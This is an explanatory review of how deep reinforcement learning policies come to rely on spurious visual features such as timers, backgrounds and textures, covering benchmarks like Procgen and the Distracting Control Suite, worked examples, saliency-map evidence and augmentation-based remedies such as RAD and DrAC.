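# Spurious and Confounding Features in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies, and Max-Min Methods for Removing Them

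## Training a policy from images and testing it on new levels

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error. The network, called the policy, picks an action, a simulator returns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions with good outcomes become more likely. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues trained policies on the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* that came to depend on the timer in the corner of the screen. Blacking out the timer during training raised the policies' scores on new levels.

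Max-min methods are designed to remove this kind of dependence. *Adversarial Style Transfer for Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman and Xue, 2023) describes a method that adds an adversary, a second network that alters the image to change the policy's action. The policy is trained to earn reward and to take the same action on the altered image as on the original. Whether this helps in new environments depends on how they differ from the training environments and on what kind of misleading feature the policy has learned.

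### States, observations and the PPO loss

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment has a state, which consists of everything that affects what happens next, such as the position and speed of each object in a game. The policy chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action, and the policy receives a reward. In an image-based task, the policy receives an observation computed from the state rather than the state itself. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats such tasks as partially observable.

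Repainting a wall changes thousands of pixels in the image but does not change the state. A single frame can also leave out part of the state. An early version of the platform game CoinRun painted the character's velocity onto the screen. The current version does not, and the game's designers report that this change made it much harder.

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid o)$, maps an observation $o$ to a probability for each action $a$. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Most algorithms discount it, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, as in Korkmaz's (2024) definition in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 90% of its value.

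Training also needs a measure of how good a particular action was. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected return from the current situation, and the advantage is the return that followed the action minus that estimate. If the value function predicts 5 and the action leads to a return of 7, the advantage is 2.

Most of the max-min methods build on Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO collects a batch of play with the current policy, then makes several passes over that batch, comparing the probability that the updated policy gives each action with the probability that the old one gave it. Its core loss is

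$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right], \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage, $r_t$ the probability ratio and $\epsilon$ a small constant, often 0.2. Take an action with advantage 2 whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The ratio is 1.4, the clip cuts it to 1.2, and the smaller of the two products is 2.4, so raising the probability still further gains nothing. If the advantage were −2 and the probability had risen all the same, the smaller product would be the unclipped −2.8, and the loss would charge the mistake in full. The clip thus stops large steps in a direction that looks good on one batch of data, and leaves the penalty for bad steps in place.

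Clipping improved performance considerably in Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robot tasks. With scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the average was 0.82 with the clip at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clip or other penalty. The full PPO objective also includes a term for the value function's error and a bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out. Rahman and Xue say they base their method on PPO, but they print the loss without the clip. New variants still start from the clipped form, including the one in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026).

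Minimizing the loss raises the probability of actions that turned out well, given the observation. The loss has no term for what the pixels mean, so any part of the observation that helps identify those actions can come to influence the policy.

### Training levels, test levels and the gap between them

A level is one instance of an environment. Many benchmarks generate each level from a seed, a number that determines everything about the level, including its layout and artwork. Kirk and colleagues call the seed, or any parameter that serves the same purpose, the context. The context stays constant within an episode and changes between episodes. In their general model, it can affect the starting state, the rules, the reward and the look of the observation.

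An experiment on generalisation needs a set of training levels and a set of test levels. Zero-shot generalisation is performance on the unseen test levels without further training. A policy with memory may still adjust to a level during an episode, since doing so does not update its weights.

The generalisation gap is a policy's average return on the training levels minus its average return on the test levels, which in most benchmarks means the full distribution of levels. A policy that averages 8 in training and 5 on the full distribution has a gap of 3. A small gap does not imply good test performance. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero, and a method can shrink the gap by making training performance worse without changing test performance. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. They add that someone choosing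 an algorithm for a new setting might prefer the one with the smaller gap, even if its test score is somewhat lower, because its training score is a better guide to performance after deployment.

### Procgen and the Distracting Control Suite

Two benchmarks recur throughout this literature, and they test different things.

Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), consists of 16 small games. All produce colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and accept the same 15 actions. Code generates the levels, choosing the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies appear. The recommended protocol in hard mode is to train on 500 levels for 200 million time steps. Rahman and Xue use easy mode, which trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and needs about an eighth of the computation. Both modes test the policy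 on the full distribution of levels.

Those training sets are deliberately small. Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 and found that PPO needed as many as 10,000 to perform as well on new levels as on the training levels. They chose 500, near the point where generalisation begins to take effect, so that a better method could still improve performance on new levels.

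Averaging raw scores across games would give more weight to games with larger score ranges. In easy mode, the top score is about 64 in StarPilot and 10 in CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues therefore rescale each score as $(R - R_{min})/(R_{max} - R_{min})$, where $R_{max}$ is the game's top score and $R_{min}$ is the score of a policy trained with its observations masked. In CoinRun, $R_{min}$ is 5, so a raw score of 7.5 becomes 0.5.

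Procgen has a drawback for studying spurious features, because one seed sets both the layout and the artwork, and a researcher cannot change one while holding the other fixed. Kirk and colleagues criticise purely procedural benchmarks on these grounds, since researchers can vary only the number of training levels. A higher test score on Procgen may mean that the policy stopped relying on backgrounds, or that it copes better with unfamiliar mazes.

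*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) changes the appearance of six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk or swinging a pole upright, without changing their physics. It adds three kinds of distraction: shifts in camera position, changes in the colours of objects, and video in the background. A number between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the camera and colour changes. Each distraction can stay constant during an episode (static) or change from frame to frame (dynamic). The easy and medium benchmarks combine all three distractions. The easy one uses strength 0.1 and 4 background videos, and the medium one uses strength 0.2 and 8 videos.

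The Distracting Control Suite supports several experiments, so a reported result is ambiguous unless it specifies which one was run. Stone and colleagues first trained policies on the clean tasks and then switched the distractions on. The best methods lost half their score at a colour strength of 0.6 and a camera strength of 0.2, and with background videos at less than a tenth of full opacity. In other runs, including the easy and medium benchmarks, the distractions were also present in training. There a leading method, QT-Opt with random cropping of the images, averaged 820 with no distractions, 343 on dynamic easy and 103 on dynamic medium, which is only just above the score with the camera facing backwards. The dynamic medium score reflects how hard it is to learn with distractions present, and is little evidence about generalisation. A further experiment tested policies on 30 background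 videos that had not appeared in training. Training on more videos helped at first, and then the benefit levelled off.

| Test | Training | Testing | Same distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen, easy | 200 levels | All levels | Yes |
| Procgen, hard | 500 levels | All levels | Yes |
| Distracting Control, clean to distracted | No distractions | Distractions on | No |
| Distracting Control, easy and medium | 4 or 8 videos, plus camera and colour changes | Same settings | Yes |
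| Distracting Control, unseen videos | Videos from the training part of a dataset | 30 videos from its test part | New videos from the same collection |

A test on the same distribution can expose only some faults. Suppose brown walls happen to coincide with jumping in a sample of 200 levels. This correlation disappears over the full distribution, so a policy that relies on it loses reward. But relying on a correlation that holds in every level the game can produce doesn't reduce the policy's reward. For example, the coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so a policy that runs right and a policy that heads for the coin can earn the same score on Procgen's test.

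### Four meanings of a misleading feature

The literature on this subject often runs together four things that call for different remedies.

Irrelevant noise, such as a randomly chosen wall colour, has no relation to reward. It can still harm the policy when there are few training levels, because some colours will coincide with the right action by chance.

A feature correlated with reward has a real connection to it in training. For example, the scenery in a side-scrolling game moves backwards as the character advances, so a cloud's position is a fair measure of progress. Song and colleagues stress that the background in their benchmark tracks progress, whereas earlier benchmarks changed the background. Either kind of feature is spurious if it predicts reward or the right action in training but not in deployment.

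In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of two variables. The standard example is from imitation learning, where a network copies an expert's actions and receives no reward. The network gets images of the road and the dashboard, including a lamp that lights up when the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the lamp is on. The lamp is an effect of braking, as *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out, and the confounder is the hazard on the road that leads to both the braking and the lamp lighting up. Even specialists use the word inconsistently. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls the lamp "the confounding variable" and a few lines later treats the hazard as the confounder, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) keeps both usages.

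Errors of this sort can go undetected in an ordinary held-out test. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) discusses driving policies with and without access to the car's own past positions. Those with access did better on held-out demonstrations but drove worse when they controlled the car.

Finally, the agent's own behaviour can create a correlation. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. An agent that always takes the same routes can infer from its location something it would otherwise have to remember. The policy is then the common cause, so this is a confounder in the causal sense. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this from the imitation case, where the agent plays no part in forming the correlation.

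The four categories overlap. The Sonic timer is a feature correlated with reward, but Suau and colleagues also list it under policy confounding, because a given time on the timer corresponds to a particular place in the level only while the agent keeps running the same way.

The max-min papers use "confounding" for both irrelevant noise and features correlated with reward. Rahman and Xue aim to remove "overfitting to confounding features", and their standard example is background colour. Their argument involves no common cause, so "spurious" or "irrelevant" would be plainer.

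### KL divergence and generative adversarial networks

The effect of an altered image on a policy can be measured by comparing the policy's action probabilities on the original and altered images. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose a policy gives left 0.9 and right 0.1 on the original frame ($p$), but 0.5 to each on a repainted frame ($q$). The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the repainted frame instead gave 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence would be about 0.04. The order of the distributions also matters, since swapping $p$ and $q$ in the first example gives about 0.51.

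Rahman and Xue multiply this quantity by a weight and add it to the policy's loss as a consistency penalty, and they train the adversary to increase it. Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, but to keep policy updates small. Their penalty compares an old and a new policy on the same observation, while the consistency penalty compares one policy's responses to two observations.

An adversary that produces whole images needs something to keep them realistic, and several methods use a generative adversarial network for this. One network, the generator, produces images, and another, the discriminator, estimates which images in a mix of real and generated ones are real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer errors and the generator to cause more, until, ideally, the generated images resemble the real ones. In Rahman and Xue's version, the generator redraws a game frame in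 another style, and its loss combines the discriminator's output with the KL term. The new frame can pass the discriminator even if it has lost an enemy or a ledge, in which case the action that was right for the original frame is no longer right.

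## How a policy comes to depend on backgrounds, timers and textures

### The Sonic experiment

The *Sonic* benchmark that Song and colleagues used has 47 training levels and 11 test levels, and rewards the policy for moving right. They trained each policy until it earned a reward of 5,000, ran it from various starting positions in the test levels, and averaged the results. They also made saliency maps, which are heat maps of how strongly each region of an image affects a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top-left corner, along with clouds and textures in the background.

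A policy trained on the scoreboard alone, with no view of Sonic, the enemies or the ground, still reached 5,000. The game is deterministic, so the same button presses at the same moments produce the same result, and a policy can learn what tends to work at each reading of the timer. That helps little in a new level, where the pits and ledges come at different moments.

Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average test reward for two standard image networks. It rose from 1052 to 1141 with NatureCNN, which has three convolutional layers, and from 1130 to 1250 with the deeper IMPALA network. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains are about two and three standard deviations.

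The gains are modest. The best of these policies scored 5,000 in training but only 1,250 on the test levels. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because test episodes begin from different positions. The scoreboard probably explains only a small part of the difference, and the rest could come from the background, unfamiliar layouts, or both.

### Separating the level's appearance from its rules

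To separate the effect of appearance from that of layout, Song and colleagues keep the states, rules and rewards the same in every level and change only the observation. They write the observation in level $\theta$ as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the state. The function $f$ produces features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the positions of the character, the monsters and the items. The function $g_\theta$ produces features particular to one level, such as its scenery, and $h$ combines the two into a single observation. Observational overfitting is what happens when a policy fits the $g_\theta$ of its training levels and then does worse under a new one.

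The function $g_\theta$ depends on the state as well as the level. A cloud that marks the character's progress in one level of Sonic marks a different place in the next. The scenery can therefore contain all the information a policy needs to act well, but encoded in a way that works in only one level.

A policy that ignores $g_\theta$ earns the same reward in every level and has no generalisation gap. Song and colleagues connect this to a bound from learning theory. With $m$ training levels, the gap is very likely to be no larger than the Rademacher complexity of the set of possible policies, plus a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$. Each training level gets a random plus or minus sign, and the Rademacher complexity is the highest signed average of rewards that any policy in the set achieves, averaged over the random signs. It is large if, for any group of levels, the set includes a policy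 that does well on that group and badly on the others. If every policy in the set ignores $g_\theta$, the rewards are all the same, the signs cancel on average, and the complexity is zero.

Bertoin and Rachelson (2022) argue in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that all levels of a game belong to a single decision process, rather than each having its own, and that each level covers a different part of the same state space. On this view, observational overfitting is the same problem as an image classifier memorising its training pictures. They distinguish it from the harder problem of performing well when the rules or rewards change. The calculations below fit either description, because neither determines which of several equally successful policies training will find.

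### A policy with two weights

A policy with two inputs shows how a useless feature gets its influence. Suppose an exit lies to the right ($s = 1$) or to the left ($s = -1$), and the background is blue ($b = 1$) or brown ($b = -1$). In training, blue always goes with an exit on the right, so $s$ and $b$ are always equal. The policy goes right with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_1 s + w_2 b$$

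and otherwise goes left. The number $z$ is the action's logit. Moving towards the exit earns a reward of 1, and moving away earns nothing.

When the exit is on the right, the expected reward is $p$. Its gradient is $p(1-p)s$ with respect to $w_1$ and $p(1-p)b$ with respect to $w_2$. Since $s = b$, the gradients are equal, and the same holds when the exit is on the left. If both weights start at zero, $p = 0.5$ and both gradients are 0.25. Each update adds the same amount to both weights, so they stay equal.

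When the weights reach (1, 1), the logit is 2 and the policy picks the right action with probability 0.88. If the background flips while the exit stays put, the logit is 1 − 1 = 0 and the probability falls to 0.50, no better than chance. A policy with weights (2, 0) earns the same reward in training, and the flip does not affect it.

| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Probability of the right action in training | After the background flips |
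|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The training reward depends only on the sum of the weights, and training never changes the difference between them. A policy could reach (2, 0) only if $w_1$ started 2 higher than $w_2$. Longer training does not help either. At (3, 3) the probability is 0.998 in training and still 0.50 after a flip.

The two weights are equal because the two features have equal scale. If the second input is $3b$ instead of $b$, the gradient on its weight is three times as large, so the weight grows three times as large. That weight also multiplies an input three times as large, so the background contributes nine times as much to the logit as the exit does. With a total logit of 2 in training, the split is 1.8 to 0.2, and flipping $b$ gives a logit of −1.6 and a probability of 0.17. A deep network is not linear, but the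 example gives one reason why a large, high-contrast background could attract more weight than a small object that matters.

Nothing in the training data favours (2, 0) over (1, 1). Max-min methods are meant to make training favour (2, 0) by having an adversary alter $b$.

### The same tie in a larger linear problem

The linear-quadratic regulator is a standard problem in control engineering. The state is a vector, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and the cost (negative reward) is quadratic. Song and colleagues use it because a policy can be a single matrix and its gradients can be computed exactly.

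In their version, $f(s) = W_c s$ and $g_\theta(s) = W_\theta s$. The matrix $W_c$ is the same in all levels, and $W_\theta$ is random for each level. The columns of each matrix have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so multiplying by the transpose recovers the state ($W_c^\top W_c s = s$, and likewise for $W_\theta$). By default, $f$ produces 100 numbers and $g_\theta$ produces 1,000. The policy multiplies the whole observation by a matrix $K$ to get the action.

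Let $P$ be the matrix that gives the best action, $Ps$, directly from the state. With only one training level, every policy of the form

$$K_\alpha = \big[\, \alpha P W_c^\top \;\;\; (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top \,\big]$$

is optimal, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The shared features contribute $\alpha Ps$ to the action, the level's own features contribute $(1-\alpha)Ps$, and the total is $Ps$. In a new level $\theta'$, the level-specific part becomes $(1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'} s$. The product of two unrelated random matrices averages zero, so a policy with $\alpha = \tfrac12$ applies half of the correct action, on average, plus noise. Only $\alpha = 1$ works everywhere.

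To see which $\alpha$ training finds, Song and colleagues analyse a problem with a single step. The state has $n$ numbers, the level-specific features have $p$, the next state is $s + a$, and the cost is half its squared length. The best action is therefore $-s$. Stack $W_c$ on top of $W_\theta$ and call the result $W$. The gradient of the cost is

$$\nabla C = (I + KW)\,W^\top$$

Because of the final factor $W^\top$, an update can change $K$ in only $n$ of its $n + p$ input directions. With $n = 10$ and $p = 1{,}000$, that is 10 directions out of 1,010.

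If $K$ starts at zero, it ends at $-\tfrac12 W^\top$, so half of the action comes from the shared features and half from features specific to the level. This is the matrix version of the weights (1, 1). Shifting weight from one half to the other would not change any training action, so the gradient in that direction is zero and gradient descent never makes the shift.

A random start adds a further problem. The starting weights in the other 1,000 directions never change. They have no effect in the training level, because no observation there has a component in those directions, but observations in other levels do. Song and colleagues derive the expected cost on new levels when the noise matrices of the training levels do not overlap. For $m$ levels and a zero start, their formula simplifies to

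$$\frac{n}{2(m+1)^2} + \frac{n^2 m}{2p(m+1)^2}$$

With $n = 10$ and $p = 1{,}000$, the cost is 1.26 after training on one level and 0.05 after training on ten, compared with 5 for a policy that does nothing. Random starting weights with a variance of 1 add about 75 to the cost with one training level and 50 with ten, which makes the policy far worse than doing nothing. This increase falls to about 1 with 100 training levels, which together cover all 1,000 noise directions. It is proportional to the variance of the starting weights, so a smaller initialisation also reduces it.

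In the full problem, where the policy acts repeatedly, the measured gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of noise dimensions. The one-step formula does not predict this, since it barely changes with $p$ once $p$ is large. Song and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds worse solutions as noise dimensions are added because the full problem's cost function is not convex. Their proof that a gap must exist covers only the one-step case, and the evidence that it widens in the full problem is experimental.

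### What extra layers and width did

Song and colleagues then replaced the single matrix $K$ with a product of several matrices. That product is itself a matrix, so the extra linear layers do not let the policy represent anything new. They still reduced the generalisation gap, as did making a two-layer policy wider, and in both cases the final matrix had smaller weights overall. This is an example of implicit regularisation, in which the structure of a network steers training towards some solutions without any explicit penalty.

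It is less clear why the measured gap fell as layers were added, since existing bounds from supervised learning rose quickly. An explicit penalty on the weights also reduced the gap, but the synthetic task makes that easy. The level-specific features always occupy the same input positions, so a penalty can simply shrink the weights attached to them, whereas scenery in a game moves around the image.

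Results with nonlinear networks were mixed. On simulated control tasks with 10 training levels, the baseline policy reached non-trivial test performance on some tasks, such as balancing a pole, but not on others. Extra depth or width could improve test scores, depending on the task and the activation function. Song and colleagues got a clearer result from a memorisation test, in which they gave image networks only the output of $g_\theta$, so that a policy could succeed only by learning a separate code for each level. NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, and IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5. A larger version of IMPALA could not memorise even 2, although it had the most parameters of the three. The number of parameters is therefore a poor predictor of how readily a network memorises scenery.

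For a more realistic test, they trained plain fully connected networks on CoinRun images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Larger networks again scored better, but they were trained on an unlimited supply of levels, so there was no fixed training set to overfit. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, regard scores on unlimited levels as a reasonable proxy for generalisation, but warn that faster learning in this setting does not always mean better generalisation from a fixed set. As with any Procgen score, a higher score here does not necessarily mean that the policy relies less on scenery.

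Song and colleagues also trained large image-classification networks on 100 CoinRun levels, where the maximum reward is 10. Of the 16 networks they list, 13 scored 10.0 in training and the other three 9.0. On new levels, the 16 networks scored between 2.5 and 6.5. Depth alone did not help much. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 on new levels.

### What more training levels change

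Training on more levels helps because some of them break the correlation between the background and the exit. In the two-weight policy, suppose the background disagrees with the exit in one level out of ten. If both weights start at zero, the first gradient is 0.25 for $w_1$ and 0.20 for $w_2$, so the weights are no longer equal and $w_1$ grows faster. The policy still learns some weight on the background, because the background agrees with the exit in the other nine levels.

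Adding training levels sharply reduces the number of background details that match the right action by chance. If 1,000 details each randomly take one of two values in each level, about one of them will match the right action in all of 10 levels. With 20 levels, the expected number is about 0.001. Real games need many more levels than this, partly because a policy can still learn to rely on a detail that matches most of the time, and partly because layouts vary too.

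Cobbe and colleagues measured the effect in CoinRun by training agents for 256 million steps each on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | NatureCNN, training | NatureCNN, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
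| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, IMPALA and NatureCNN both solve nearly every training level but only two-thirds of new ones. With 4,000 training levels, IMPALA's success rate on new levels is within two percentage points of its training rate, while NatureCNN's gap is still 12 points. NatureCNN also solves a smaller share of its training levels as the set grows.

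Training performance can also improve with more levels. In a larger game called CoinRun-Platforms, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply, while the test score rose from 2.2 to 15.9. Cobbe and colleagues saw the same upturn in training scores in many Procgen games. They attribute it to the range of easy and hard levels in a large set, and to skills learned on some levels starting to help on others.

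These curves measure more than reliance on scenery. Cobbe and colleagues also trained policies in simple mazes made up of walls, empty cells and a goal. When trained on 16,000 mazes, the policies solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones, a larger gap than IMPALA had in CoinRun with the same number of levels. The comparison is rough because the maze policies used a memory component that the CoinRun policies lacked. But the mazes have almost no scenery, so the maze policies must have overfit mostly to the layouts.

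Training on levels in a fixed order is especially harmful to generalization. In another Procgen experiment, every training episode began on the same level and moved to the next one in a fixed sequence whenever the policy succeeded. Cobbe and colleagues found that policies became competent on the first several levels in most games, but a test with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

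*Understanding RL Vision* provides more direct evidence about scenery, from networks trained on CoinRun. In one network trained on just 100 levels, the estimate of future reward rose smoothly as the character advanced, and the features behind the estimate focused on irrelevant background objects. The article's interpretation is that the network had memorised the number of steps left in each level. CoinRun has no timer on screen, so the background appears to have served as one. Networks trained on 100 levels solved about 63% of new levels, compared with 74% for those trained on 1,000 levels, 97% for 10,000 and 99% for 100,000.

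No number of levels helps against a correlation that holds in all of them, such as the position of CoinRun's coin.

### What saliency maps can and cannot show

Much of the evidence that policies rely on backgrounds comes from saliency maps. These are a form of attribution, which *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) describes as one of the most widely used ways to explain machine learning models. A common way to make a saliency map is to blur or mask a small region of the image and measure how much the action logits change. Regions that cause a large change appear bright on the map.

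This works well on the two-weight policy. At (1, 1), setting $b$ to zero lowers the logit by 1, as does setting $s$ to zero. At (2, 0), setting $b$ to zero has no effect. The map would therefore distinguish the two policies, but it would not show that $b$ is the spurious feature, because that depends on how $b$ behaves outside the training levels.

Saliency maps can also expose reliance on a feature when researchers know where to look. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes networks trained to copy an expert player from Atari frames with added "hint pixels". The hints helped predict the expert's choice for some networks and were random for others. All the networks performed at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. Saliency maps showed a clear difference between the groups in all three games the researchers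 tried.

It is much harder to explain an agent's behavior from the bright regions of a saliency map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims based on saliency maps from 11 papers and found that only three came with further experimental evidence. They also point out that blurring pixels produces images the game could never generate, and the network's response to such images may mean little. In their own experiments, they changed the game's state and used the game to render the new image.

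Atrey and colleagues ran one test on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The saliency map was bright around a tunnel through the bricks, which fits the popular idea that the policy aims for tunnels. If that idea explained the brightness, the bright area should move with the tunnel. But when they shifted or reflected the bricks, the pattern around the tunnel changed, and its brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

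Atrey and colleagues found a case similar to Sonic in Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. They altered the score in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. Each alteration changed the reward the policy earned over time, typically because the character died early, so the policy did depend on the score. But the saliency maps stayed close to the original pattern each time, and the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps pointed to a real dependence on the score but were not a useful measure of how much it could hurt the policy's performance.

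Attribution can also miss part of what a network uses. *Understanding RL Vision* edited a network's weights to remove a feature that appeared to detect buzzsaws, one of CoinRun's hazards. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and other failures hardly changed, so the feature affected behaviour as the attribution had suggested. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the share to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

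Maps may be hardest to read for the networks that overfit most. For the same article, two researchers judged whether the features of various CoinRun networks made sense. On average, they rated about 20% of features as interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, and about 84% in those trained on 100,000. The judgements were subjective, and for one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of features as interpretable and the other 8.75%. The article calls its general hypothesis, that diverse training produces interpretable features, "highly unproven".

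Two experiments support the saliency map's evidence that Sonic policies depend on the scoreboard. Agents that saw only the scoreboard during training could still earn the training reward, and agents trained with it covered scored higher in testing. Song and colleagues do not report the most direct test, which would be to change the timer's reading while a trained policy plays and see whether the policy's actions change. For the clouds and textures, they offer only the saliency maps and the observation that scenery moves as the character advances.

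## Removing appearance features without an adversary

Training on more levels weakens chance links between scenery and action, but new levels may be hard to make or unavailable. An easier option is to change the appearance of existing levels. The methods below make random changes to the image or to the network's internal features, and they serve as baselines for the max-min methods. Each assumes that its changes do not affect which action is correct.

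### Random changes to the training images

*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee et al., 2020) proposed RAD, a method that leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. The policy plays on ordinary frames. Before each update, the training code randomly changes the stored frames, and the algorithm treats the altered frames as the ones the policy acted on. If the policy receives several consecutive frames at once, all of them get the same change so that motion remains visible.

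The ten image changes tested include flips, rotations, crops (which keep a random patch) and cutout (which covers a small area with a black rectangle). These move or hide parts of the image. Others alter the colours, such as greyscale, colour jitter (random shifts in hue, saturation and brightness) and random convolution (which passes the image through a small filter with random weights).

The choice of image augmentation strongly affects how well a policy does on new levels. On Procgen's BigFish, with 200 training levels and three runs per method, PPO scored 4.3 on new levels. Random crops raised this to 6.7, while colour jitter lowered it to 1.5 and random convolution to 1.2. On Jumper, none of the eight augmentations tested beat PPO's score of 6.0 with 200 training levels.

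The ranking changed when Laskin and colleagues trained policies on 500 CoinRun levels with half of the game's artwork and tested them on levels with the other half. Random convolution, colour jitter and coloured cutouts all helped more than crops, which leave colours alone and so do little to stop a policy relying on a blue background. The researchers also tested the crop's two effects separately on a simulated walking task. Shifting the image gave the benefit, and hiding its edges had little effect. The gain from crops on BigFish is therefore weak evidence that the policy stopped using scenery.

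A crop can also cut off an enemy at the edge of the screen. A flip can do more harm because it can make the stored action wrong for the new frame. In the two-weight example from the previous section, the exit is on the right, the background is blue, and going right earns a reward of 1. Mirroring the frame moves the exit to the left but leaves the stored action as "right" and the stored reward as 1. At zero weights, the exit's weight gets a gradient of 0.25 from the original frame and −0.25 from the mirrored one, so with an equal mix of the two, the policy learns nothing about the exit. The background is blue in both frames, so its weight gets 0.25 from each, and the policy learns to rely on the background alone.

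### Moving the changes into a consistency penalty

RAD also interferes with PPO's probability ratio, as Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) point out in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The ratio should be 1 before the first update, because the policy has not changed. But RAD divides the action's probability on the altered frame by its probability on the original. If these are 0.9 and 0.5, the ratio starts at 1.8. With a positive advantage, the clip cuts the ratio to 1.2 and the frame contributes no gradient.

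Their method, data-regularized actor-critic (DrAC), computes the PPO objective on original frames only. The altered frame $f(o)$ appears in two penalties, one on the policy and one on the value function:

$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r\,(G_\pi + G_V)$$

$$G_\pi = \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid f(o))\big], \qquad G_V = \big(V(o) - V(f(o))\big)^2$$

Training maximises $J_{\text{DrAC}}$, and Raileanu and colleagues set $\alpha_r$ to 0.1. The gradient of the penalties passes only through the altered frame, so the update pulls the action probabilities on that frame towards those on the original frame, which serve as a fixed target.

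This penalty breaks the tie in the two-weight example if $f$ flips the background. At weights (1, 1), the flip changes the probability of the right action from 0.88 to 0.50, and the divergence is about 0.33. At (2, 0), the divergence is zero. The update raises the altered logit $w_1 - w_2$ toward the original one by increasing $w_1$ and decreasing $w_2$, which moves the weights toward (2, 0).

But the designer has to know to flip the background. If $f$ flips the exit instead, the altered logit is $w_2 - w_1$, and the same penalty drives the policy towards (0, 2), where it follows the background and ignores the exit.

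On three Procgen games, with greyscale and random convolution as augmentations, RAD scored far below PPO, while DrAC matched or beat it. RAD's poor results with colour changes may therefore come from the distorted ratio, so they do not prove that the policy needed the colour information.

Intuition is a poor guide to the right $f$. Ninja and Jumper look alike, but colour jitter worked best on Ninja and random convolution on Jumper. Crops were best in about half of the 16 games. To automate the choice, Raileanu and colleagues treat it as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the payoffs. Before update $t$, it picks the change that maximises

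$$Q_t(f) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(f)}}$$

where $Q_t(f)$ is the average return after the last ten updates that used $f$, and $N_t(f)$ is the number of times the algorithm has picked $f$. The second term favours options it has rarely tried. This version is called UCB-DrAC, after the upper confidence bound rule it uses.

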